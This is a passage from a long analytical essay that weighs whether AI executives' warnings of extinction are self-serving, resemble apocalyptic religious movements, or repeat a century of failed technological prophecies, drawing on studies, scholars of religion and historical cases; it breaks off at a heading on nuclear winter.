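The argument changed after Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down. But he wanted them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop seeking an approval process that would override product liability law, which lets people sue over harm a product causes.

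Antitrust law limits what rivals can agree to hold back. A waiver of those limits would let AI companies slow down together and save them some of the cost of competing. A company that sincerely feared the race would want a waiver just as much as a company that wanted a cartel, so asking for one is poor evidence of either motive. The terms of an agreement would be better evidence, since the companies don't need to fix prices or divide up customers to make AI safer.

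### Drawing attention away from present harms

The Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) two days after Amodei's essay. Lennard argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harms AI already causes, whether or not the executives believe what they say. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and as schools were banning AI from classrooms.

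Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in Undark in 2023 that a focus on extinction might suit the companies because it would cost them far less than dealing with bias, surveillance, lost jobs and energy use. He expected "mitigating the risk of extinction" to mean mostly vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Calo knew many of the signatories of that year's statement on extinction risk and thought most of them were sincere.

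*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether stories about extinction make people less worried about present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated some or all of three things: whether AI could cause particular outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within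 ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of effects that Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that an effect is real.

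| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
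| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, these changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in how much people thought present harms would matter, only just missed statistical significance, but it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

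This is good evidence against one version of the distraction theory, but not quite Lennard's. The participants read a few headlines and answered some questions. None had to choose between two stories, as an editor does, or between two bills, as a legislator with limited time does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes was also careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

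Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems, the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts. The researchers conclude that the theory is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but anyone can check what happened to the bills.

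Critics can find better support in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025). They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health do raise concern. This gives campaigners a reason to talk more about present harms. It also suggests that extinction would make a poor distraction from them, since it is harder to alarm people about it.

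The politics of data centres also fit the theory badly. Fortune reported in August that one of Amodei's critics blamed him for feeding the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres around the US. If that critic is right, the warnings add to the pressure that Lennard thinks they relieve.

### The warner as rescuer

Warning of a danger can also make a company look like the right one to handle it. Ng parodies this pitch as "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!"

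Karpf makes the argument even though he thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. He thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first, because Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the listing. Amodei's essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on common rules among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with China. Karpf thinks all three would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. He objects most to letting the industry design its own supervision, however good its leaders' intentions, and would rather see government agencies enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm.

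Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men who build technologies most people can't comprehend, and that these men now seem to believe it. Men who think only they can understand the danger could easily conclude that only they can manage it.

This theory fits Anthropic better than the other theories do. The colleagues Coxon described trusted no rival to be as responsible as themselves. That is the rescuer's belief, and they seem to have held it sincerely. The theory fits Altman and Musk less well, at least in September, because they were endorsing a competitor's plan, which made him look like the responsible one.

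Amodei's offer to let in evaluators is harder to interpret. They could find something embarrassing, which is a real risk for a company that promotes itself as careful, though Karpf doubts they would be independent enough to matter. A company that casts itself as a rescuer should be much less willing to accept rules that somebody else writes and enforces.

### Would such plots make sense?

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false" and says such plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. He notes that the leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

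AI was already unpopular, and telling people that it might kill them is unlikely to make it more popular. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only one in ten said the opposite. In October 2026 Serazio, who thinks the warnings help to sell AI, still called it "deeply unpopular", citing a newer Pew survey. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because worried voters and politicians would probably demand more of it. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

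This argument is strong against a deliberate plot but weaker against the idea that the warnings benefit the companies. Companies sometimes choose bad strategies, and voters, corporate customers and investors can react differently to the same warning. Calo points out that people who run businesses have a more immediate fear of being left behind by competitors who use AI. A bank executive could hate the thought of extinction and still sign a contract with Anthropic. The fall in share prices is also weak evidence, because it lasted only days and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares.

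Serazio answers the sincerity argument by saying that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. Adam Becker, also quoted in the Religion News Service article, similarly thinks that people who sincerely predict doom serve the same interests as people who promise salvation. Evidence of sincerity can't refute this, because it is a claim about what the warnings do, not why people make them. For the same reason, it doesn't explain the warnings. Dentists make money when they recommend regular check-ups, but that usually isn't why they recommend them.

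### Interest without lying

These objections are weaker against the more modest claim that interests can influence which warnings people voice and which remedies they propose, even if everyone means what they say.

Ng describes how someone could say something mild about the dangers of AI, get attention or praise for it, and become more alarmist over time. They would then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. They could believe every statement when they make it.

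Business interests can also lead people to play down the danger. Obsolete attributes Altman's and Amodei's more cheerful tone to the investors, lawyers and regulators that growing companies have to deal with. It also says that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his talk of AI danger, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Coxon's claim that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press fits this pattern.

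The influence of people's interests is easier to see in the remedies they propose. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no models to sell, want AI development stopped. Amodei, whose company is preparing to list its shares, wants only to slow it down, under rules that resemble Anthropic's own practices. Sacks, a venture capitalist, would rather allow lawsuits after AI causes harm than require approval before a model is released. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders, who have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated, have also promoted the claim that AI safety is a plot.

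This match between interests and policies doesn't prove that the interests came first. Someone who thinks AI development must stop is unlikely to found an AI company, so people's beliefs may have determined their jobs. Even so, Amodei's remedies deserve more suspicion than his warning, because the remedies could clearly help Anthropic and it is doubtful that the warning does.

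## The case that this is an apocalyptic movement

Other critics focus less on money than on the beliefs of those who warn of extinction. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes of a "cult of AI" whose ideas have spread well beyond the fringes of the technology industry. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, refers to "worshippers of machines". The charge also comes from AI enthusiasts such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has called those who spread fear of the technology "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

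"Cult" is mostly an insult. Scholars of religion have more exact terms, and we can check how well the company leaders fit them.

### What makes a movement apocalyptic

Millenarianism is belief in an imminent and total transformation of the world that saves a chosen group. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval Christian sects, identified millenarian movements by the kind of salvation they expected. It had five marks:

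- Collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- Earthly: it happens in this world and not in heaven.
- Imminent: it will come soon and suddenly.
- Total: it brings perfection, where an ordinary reform would bring improvement.
- Miraculous: supernatural agents bring it about, or help to.

Cohn's five criteria all describe salvation, and none mentions a catastrophe, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone, with nothing good to follow, is not a millenarian by his definition. This is easy to miss because "apocalyptic" now usually means disastrous. The original Greek word meant a revelation, and ancient apocalypses encouraged people who were suffering.

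Apocalypticism is a broader term. In *Apocalypticism as a Worldview in Ancient Judaism*, the biblical scholar John Collins treats it as a worldview that developed in ancient Judaism, in which transcendent powers govern the world and human destiny reaches beyond the present order. He connects it to people's concern with death and human limits as well as to particular historical crises.

Some definitions are much looser. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a research centre that studies these movements, includes belief in the "impending or possible" destruction of the world, or in a global catastrophe. Everyone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk would meet that part of the definition, as would anyone who thinks a large nuclear war could happen. CenSAMM concentrates on religious accounts and calls its own definition "loose and imperfect".

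Avertive apocalypticism is the category that most resembles the AI warnings. In *Avertive Apocalypticism*, Wojcik (2011) uses the term for beliefs that the world faces imminent destruction but that people can prevent it through particular spiritual or ritual actions. He calls it avertive millennialism if believers also expect a paradise afterwards. His examples include the Harmonic Convergence of August 1987, when tens of thousands of people around the world gathered at places such as Stonehenge and Machu Picchu to chant and meditate. Its promoter, José Argüelles, drew on the Mayan calendar, and the organisers believed the world would enter a cycle of destruction unless at least 144,000 people took part. Afterwards they said they had saved the world and begun a New Age.

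In most of Wojcik's cases, people can prevent the disaster only by obeying a god or a prophet, or by following a cosmic plan. Critics tend to leave out this requirement, though it matters a great deal for AI.

Scholars disagree about how to define millenarianism. Svenungsson says in *Millenarianism* that any exact definition has to be partly stipulative. Whether Amodei or Altman is a millenarian therefore depends partly on the definition. It is more useful to ask which features they share with millenarian movements and what those features reveal.

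### Religion in the history of AI

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, noticed apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s and published a book called *Apocalyptic AI* in 2010. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he argues that AI and robotics researchers adopted the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those apocalypses, believers see a world divided between good and evil, and evil seems to be winning. They feel alienated from this world, and death is the most visible sign of what is wrong with it. They expect a transformation that will abolish evil and remake both the world and human beings.

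The comparison fits Ray Kurzweil well. He is an inventor who has predicted since the 1990s that humans will merge with technology, and he expects the merger to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. When AP (2025) asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

The apocalyptic label fits the people who warn of extinction less well. Geraci reserves it for optimists who expect something better to follow the end of the world. He would call a story in which the world merely ends "eschatological", and Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans fits that description. Geraci also told AP that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious". If he is right, we should expect religious patterns nearly everywhere, not only in Silicon Valley.

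The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both hopes and fears about AI. She attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. About 50 or 60 people came, most of them young. Speakers looked forward to the end of suffering and death. When she suggested that their search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded religious, they strongly denied it.

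Singler also followed LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. In 2010, a member with the username Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage", and banned the topic. Some members said the argument reminded them of what they had heard in Sunday school. Yet in a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of those who answered a question about religion said they held no religious views.

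So people who reject religion can argue themselves into believing in something very like hell. But Singler mostly read the forum without taking part, and Roko's post is its most notorious episode, so her work doesn't show how common such fears were. Roko's argument also differs from the executives' warnings in that it would give anyone who believed it a reason to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

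### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most ambitious version of the religious comparison in 2023. They argued that an overlapping set of seven beliefs drives the race to build AI that matches or surpasses people, and named it TESCREAL after the initials:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism, a community of the 1990s that discussed AI, uploading minds to computers and living on other planets.
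- Singularitarianism, the belief that AI surpassing human intelligence would be good and that people should help it happen.
- Cosmism, which imagines humans merging with technology and fulfilling the promises of religion.
- Rationalism, the movement that formed around LessWrong.
- Effective altruism, which applies a similar style of reasoning to charity and ethics.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

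In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the movement a "secular religion" that promises immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". Torres grew up in an evangelical church, left it for transhumanism, and then left that too. They think AI "doomers" belong to the same family as accelerationists, who want rapid and unregulated development, and that the two groups disagree mainly about timing.

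TESCREAL groups Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, with accelerationists, who mostly think the existential risk is low. If they share a faith, something else must explain why only Yudkowsky is warning people. TESCREAL better explains why a few communities were arguing about superintelligence long before most people had heard of it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar complains that the idea is "highly polemical" and ignores strands of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, thinks it is dishonest to group rationalists with Andreessen. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan concedes that the factions overlap somewhat, and compares them to Lutherans who most dislike other kinds of Lutheran.

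### How close the leaders are to this community

Geraci, Singler and Torres have shown religious patterns most clearly among futurists, forum members and activists. The company leaders have ties to these people. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in human-level AI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. According to Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's writings. Many of Anthropic's founders and some of its first backers had connections to effective altruism, and Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

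Altman's ties to the movement go beyond an interest in safety. Torres writes in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* that Altman signed up in 2018 to have his brain preserved so that someone could digitise it later. Altman told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. Geraci's description of people who hope technology will defeat death fits him rather well.

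These connections make it unlikely that the leaders all formed their fears independently, so their agreement should count for less than it would among four strangers. But people can take an idea from a community and leave much of the rest. Altman learned about superintelligence partly from Yudkowsky and set out to build it, though Yudkowsky thinks building it will kill everyone. Amodei has rejected "quasi-religious" thinking and the older argument about power-seeking.

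The wider community is also divided over the companies. Brennan has friends at Anthropic, knows others who see it as part of the problem, and describes parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct".

Some people organise their lives around saving the world from AI. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) summarises a New Yorker profile of a group in northern Vermont whose charismatic founder tells followers to cut off all contact with an outside world full of technological demons. An executive who spends the week with investors, customers and government officials lives very differently.

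There has also been violence. In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. He had said he feared human extinction and had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and the great majority of other AI safety advocates condemned the attack. The attack, whose target was an executive, is not evidence about why executives warn of extinction.

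### Cohn's marks, one at a time

The first mark, collective salvation, fits the leaders poorly, because Cohn meant salvation for the faithful. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that AI would defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. People wouldn't have to believe in AI to benefit. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, replies that only people with access to the right tools will reach the technological heaven. This is a serious worry about inequality, but being able to afford a technology doesn't make someone one of the faithful. Believers aren't spared from the danger either, since a hostile superintelligence would kill both Hubinger and his critics.

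The leaders do expect their paradise on earth, or at least in the physical universe. This hardly counts as evidence that the movement is apocalyptic, because almost every forecast about technology concerns the physical universe.

Imminence fits much better. Amodei wrote that the benefits could arrive over five to ten years. The Observer's *The doomsday mirage* (2026) reports that Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Musk told the Guardian that money won't matter in 2036. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, the essayist Sam Kahn (2026) compares this to a preacher's vision of the lion lying down with the lamb, and sees no particular reason to think AI will abolish money by then. Musk's prediction does sound wildly overconfident, but anyone will be able to check it in 2036.

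*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) contains a better criticism, from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired. Kelly points out that an exponential curve looks as if it is just about to take off wherever you stand on it, so the great transformation will always seem imminent. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that everything is about to change. It is a weaker objection to arguments based on things that have already happened, such as AI taking over most of the coding at the biggest AI firms.

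AI leaders also expect total change, as apocalyptic movements do. Altman has described "this once-in-human-history transition" after which people will no longer be the smartest things on the planet. The leaders who promise paradise also warn of catastrophe, as when Musk spoke of a "non-trivial" chance of "civilization destruction". Kelly complains that AI is supposed either to make people immortal or to kill them all, with "nothing in between". That fairly describes how Musk often talks, but it fits Amodei less well, since he also fears many outcomes in between, such as very expensive cyberattacks.

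Amodei's and Altman's warnings also differ from the Book of Revelation, in which terrible suffering comes first and the new world follows. For them, disaster and paradise are alternatives, because if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to enjoy the cures. Thelot, by contrast, thinks AI doom works as Revelation does, with a cataclysm that is "not only inevitable but necessary". Torres quotes technologists who would welcome digital successors to humanity, such as Google's co-founder Larry Page, but people who would welcome that have little reason to warn about human extinction.

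The last mark, the miraculous, doesn't fit, though critics can point to plenty of religious language. Altman has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky", Musk of a "digital god", and Hinton told AP that AI "really is godlike". Maréchal describes the superintelligence in the industry's pitch as "omniscient and omnipotent". Geraci says that believers simply "slide out God" and put supposed laws of science in his place.

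Cohn, however, meant agents that the believers themselves regarded as supernatural. The AI leaders are talking about software that runs on chips and needs electricity. Even Amodei's imagined country of geniuses might fail to take over the world. His forecast may be badly wrong, but it is about machines, so it lacks the supernatural agent that made salvation miraculous in Cohn's sense.

### The chosen few, and their doubts

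Critics often mention a feature that is not on Cohn's list, a small group with a special part to play. Gilman writes that "a small caste of initiates" believes it is overseeing the last judgment. Max Tegmark, a physicist who himself campaigns about the dangers of AI, told AP that the four big AI chief executives are like prophets, each saying "this is so dangerous and so scary that I have to do it". This is the strongest resemblance, and it matches what Coxon said about his colleagues at Anthropic. The labs' private knowledge makes it stronger still. Until outside evaluators see the same results, the public has to trust Pachocki's account of them, much as it would have to trust someone who reported a vision.

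People in apocalyptic movements can hedge their predictions, which weakens the argument, often made in defence of AI leaders, that they differ from prophets because they give probabilities instead of claiming certainty. Wojcik quotes a group that believed in messages from a spaceship commander, one of which said that "there is a chance this can all be averted" and that the chance shrank every day. Elizabeth Clare Prophet, whose church built fallout shelters in Montana, gave a range of dates on which nuclear war might come and later called the shelters an "insurance policy". A probability is better evidence of careful thought if it changes when the evidence does, and checking this requires a record of the person's past estimates.

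Open disagreement among the people giving these warnings is better evidence about whether they form an apocalyptic movement. Hassabis rejects the kind of percentage estimate that Amodei gives. Hubinger said publicly that his own employer had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Christiano gives his warnings while serving on OpenAI's board.

Religions have internal disputes too, and Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, compares the AI factions to "sects or denominations". But CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) cites the scholar Dale Allison's list of features that recur in millenarian movements, including loyalty, a charismatic leader and an authoritative new message. Employees who contradict their leader on the most important question and keep their jobs fit that list poorly.

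### Nuclear war and climate change

A checklist for apocalyptic movements should distinguish them from ordinary warnings about large dangers. Wojcik's chapter includes cases that make this hard. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell argued that a large nuclear war would end civilisation and that disarmament could prevent it. Wojcik mentions Schell's book alongside Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Al Gore's film about climate change, as warnings of catastrophe meant to make people act. He notes that such warnings need not involve a divine plan, and that avertive beliefs, which hold that catastrophe can be prevented, may lead people to confront genuine threats.

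Many critics of the AI warners change Cohn's test without saying so, by applying his marks to the catastrophe instead of the salvation. Schell would then meet four of the five, because nuclear war threatened everyone, would happen on earth, could come suddenly, and would change life completely. He would miss only the supernatural, which the AI warnings also lack. Climate scientists would meet several marks too, since they warn of worldwide harm that has already begun and ask people to change how they live. Used this way, the test mostly picks out people who are worried about a very large danger.

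Thelot's version has the same problem. Thelot finds six steps in most millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Astronomers warning of a real asteroid would therefore fit much of the pattern. Thelot nonetheless concludes from the resemblance that AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That conclusion requires evidence about AI, which the resemblance does not provide.

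Torres also fits the looser checklist. They believe that even the best outcome of the AI race would leave humanity "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", and they urge people to resist it as they would a killer asteroid. They blame a powerful group that, in their view, holds a false faith. Torres could be right about all of this, but it would be odd to dismiss Hubinger for believing that AI may cause extinction soon and yet accept that claim from Torres.

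People can also use the label to discredit opponents. CenSAMM notes that liberal political writers have used millenarian language to portray rivals on the left and right as fanatics. Andreessen made his remark about an apocalypse cult on the day of the attack on Altman's home, in an argument about whom to blame for it.

Cohn's original criteria work better than the loosened ones because they concern salvation. The table compares the Harmonic Convergence and Schell with Amodei, who has written the most about both the danger and the hope.

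| | Harmonic Convergence | Schell | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A cycle of worldly destruction | Nuclear war | Loss of control over AI, or its misuse |
| How to avert it | Ceremonies at sacred places | Disarmament | Slower development and outside testing |
| What follows success | A New Age of harmony | Civilisation survives | Most diseases defeated, billions lifted out of poverty |
| Superhuman authority | A cosmic plan in the Mayan calendar | None | None |

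Amodei's hopes resemble those of the Harmonic Convergence's participants, but his proposals for avoiding disaster resemble Schell's. The comparison with millenarianism therefore gives more reason to doubt the leaders' promises than their warnings. If belief in a coming paradise distorts their judgement, it probably makes them more willing to keep building AI and more likely to think the danger is manageable.

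The remedies people propose are a better guide to whether they belong to an apocalyptic movement, because an outsider can ask why each remedy should work. Argüelles said that 144,000 people could save the world by gathering at sacred places, but only someone who accepted his reading of the Mayan calendar had a reason to believe it. Schell wanted countries to give up their nuclear weapons, and even people who thought he was hysterical could see that countries without such weapons can't fire them. Amodei's proposals are closer to Schell's. A sceptic can understand why testing might reveal that a model is dangerous, and can argue that the tests aren't good enough without disputing anyone's faith.

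## The case that it repeats older prophecies of doom

Critics who see the AI warnings as the latest in a long line of failed prophecies can point to the record, which includes about a century of warnings about technology. None of the prophesied ends of the world has happened so far. This argument doesn't depend on who Amodei's friends are or whether he hopes for paradise.

Some earlier warnings described a disaster that people could still prevent, while others described one that would happen whatever they did. If the disaster doesn't happen, that counts more heavily against the second kind of warning.

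### Prophets and apocalyptic writers

The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber (1957) found both kinds of warning in ancient Jewish writing. *Prophecy, apocalyptic, and the historical hour* contrasts the prophet with the apocalyptic writer. A prophet such as Jeremiah talks about the future so that people will turn back, and their decision helps to settle what happens. An apocalyptic writer treats the future as already settled and only reveals it to readers early. Friedman, in *The Faith of the Bible*, explains that Buber saw a hidden alternative even when a prophet announced disaster unconditionally, because this could drive people to despair and so make them change.

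In the Book of Jonah, for example, the prophet tells the city of Nineveh that it will fall in forty days and mentions no way out. The people repent and God spares them, which makes Jonah furious.

Buber strongly preferred the prophetic to the apocalyptic. *Between Prophecy and Apocalypse* (Wycoff, 2021) describes how he sorted socialists in the same way, calling utopians who built voluntary communities prophetic and Marxists who trusted in the course of history apocalyptic. According to *The Kingdom of God. Martin Buber's Critique of Messianic Politics* (Mendes-Flohr, 2008), the murder of his friend Gustav Landauer after the Bavarian revolution of 1918–19 convinced Buber that trying to redeem the world all at once was a tragic mistake. "Apocalyptic" is therefore partly an insult when Buber uses it, but anyone can use his test, which is whether the speaker thinks the listeners can change the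 outcome.

Most of the AI warnings are prophetic by this test. Yudkowsky and Soares put the condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Christiano's statement was also conditional. Amodei asks companies to slow down, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" is harder to classify, because it leaves the outcome open but doesn't include what would change it.

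The leaders sound more apocalyptic when they talk about the technology itself. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) cites a 2016 interview in which Altman saw "absolutely no reason" to doubt that hardware able to replicate his brain would exist within about thirteen years. The colleagues Coxon described at Anthropic assumed that less careful rivals would press on whatever they themselves did. Someone can believe that the arrival of superintelligence is fixed and only our survival is open. Yudkowsky leaves both open, because he thinks governments could stop anyone from building it. This makes him more of a prophet on Buber's scale than many of the executives, even though he is much gloomier.

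### Reading Altman beside Jeremiah

Lagerkvist and colleagues, who work in media studies, Old Testament studies and philosophy, argue that AI's public figures unintentionally re-enact the Hebrew prophets. Their term "prophetic memory" refers to habits and phrases from the Bible that speakers use without realizing it and that still lend them authority. The prophets came forward in times of crisis, mixed warnings of doom with hope, and claimed to see what others couldn't. On this account, Altman does much the same when he promises cures for all diseases one year and signs a statement about extinction the next.

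The three scholars began with people who were prominent in the international press in 2023, who led them to further interviews, books and posts. They searched for texts that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and chose those that showed the rhetoric they wanted to study. They then read the passages closely, as a biblical scholar reads scripture.

Their best parallel is between the book of Jeremiah and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself". In Jeremiah 4, the prophet looks to the heavens and sees no light, which recalls the darkness before creation in Genesis. The resemblance may help explain why Harari's sentence is so chilling. But Harari doesn't run an AI company, so the parallel reveals little about the people who do.

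The reading of Altman is weaker. He told an interviewer that "we'll see in the coming years" language models good enough to challenge Google's search engine, and the article connects this to two Hebrew words for a prophet that come from verbs of seeing. Lagerkvist and colleagues admit that the phrase may sound commonplace but reply that what matters is who says it. By that standard, a central banker who answers a question about next year's inflation would also count as a prophet. They also point out that Harari denies being a prophet, as the prophet Amos did. If people count as prophetic whether they claim to see the future or deny it, it is hard to think of a forecaster who would not qualify.

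Searching for apocalyptic texts is also bound to turn some up. The article is explicitly not meant to be comprehensive, so it doesn't show how much of what AI leaders say sounds like this, or whether executives in other industries sound any different. A likeness also doesn't show where the language came from, since Jeremiah and Harari may both have chosen images of darkness because people are afraid of the dark.

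Close reading can show the form a warning takes and why that form might move people who have never opened a Bible, but it can't show whether the warning is true. Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge this. They end with the Hebrew Bible's three marks of a false prophet, who speaks for the wrong god, speaks without being sent, or makes predictions that fail. They conclude that we will know the true AI prophets only once their predictions come true. Jonah would fail that test, because Nineveh heeded his warning and was spared.

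### A century of technological dooms

Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, is the fullest recent account of the catastrophes people have expected from technology. It finds no popular fear of this kind before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice.

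The essay describes a pattern that most later fears have followed. Intellectuals first identify something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme. Some then write vivid accounts of it happening within a decade or two, usually with careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these accounts without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, and hardly anyone announces that the danger has passed.

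| Warning | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing and gas, 1918–39 | The next war would destroy European civilisation | The next war | Tens of millions died, but civilisation survived |
| Cobalt bombs, 1950 | Fallout could kill everyone on earth | None | No country is known to have built one |
| *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Hundreds of millions would starve | The 1970s | Famines killed far fewer, and food per person rose |
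| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Continued growth would end in collapse | Within 100 years | No collapse so far |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Smoke from burning cities would cause worldwide famine | After a nuclear war | No nuclear war |

In a parliamentary debate in 1932, the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that European civilisation would be "wiped out" by air power in the next war. Clement Attlee, then a Labour MP, wanted to put civil aviation under international control because he had the same fear. In Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, poison gas kills the whole population of Europe. British defence planners estimated in 1937 that bombing could kill 600,000 people within two months. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war, and neither side dropped gas on the other's cities. Palladium notes that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had outgrown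 their pre-war populations within about a decade.

Baldwin was wrong that the next war would destroy civilisation, but it would be odd to call his warning a false alarm. Any record that sorts predictions only into "doom" and "no doom" has to count the Second World War as "no doom" because civilisation survived. Palladium plays down the new weapons by arguing that bullets and shells did almost all of the killing, but this leaves out the millions who starved and the millions whom the Nazis murdered in gas chambers.

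In 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard drew attention to cobalt bombs, whose fallout would stay lethal for years, while ordinary fallout fades within days. He described what would soon be possible without predicting that anyone would do it. Palladium argues that the fallout couldn't have covered the globe anyway, because the weather spreads it too unevenly.

*The Population Bomb*, published by the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1968, contains the clearest failed prediction. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia had terrible famines, but none on that scale. Farmers planted higher-yielding wheat and rice, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did in 1968.

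*The Limits to Growth* is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. It used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and concluded in 1972 that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. That prediction runs to 2072, and it was conditional, because the book also said that people could change course. The book also calculated how soon known reserves would run out if consumption kept growing, and those figures did fail. They gave oil about twenty years, but companies kept finding more. Palladium makes the broader claim that the normal operation of industry solved the problems of resources and pollution. Yet by its own account, most rich countries ordered factories to clean up during the 1970s, which suggests that the warnings about pollution helped.

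### Nuclear winter

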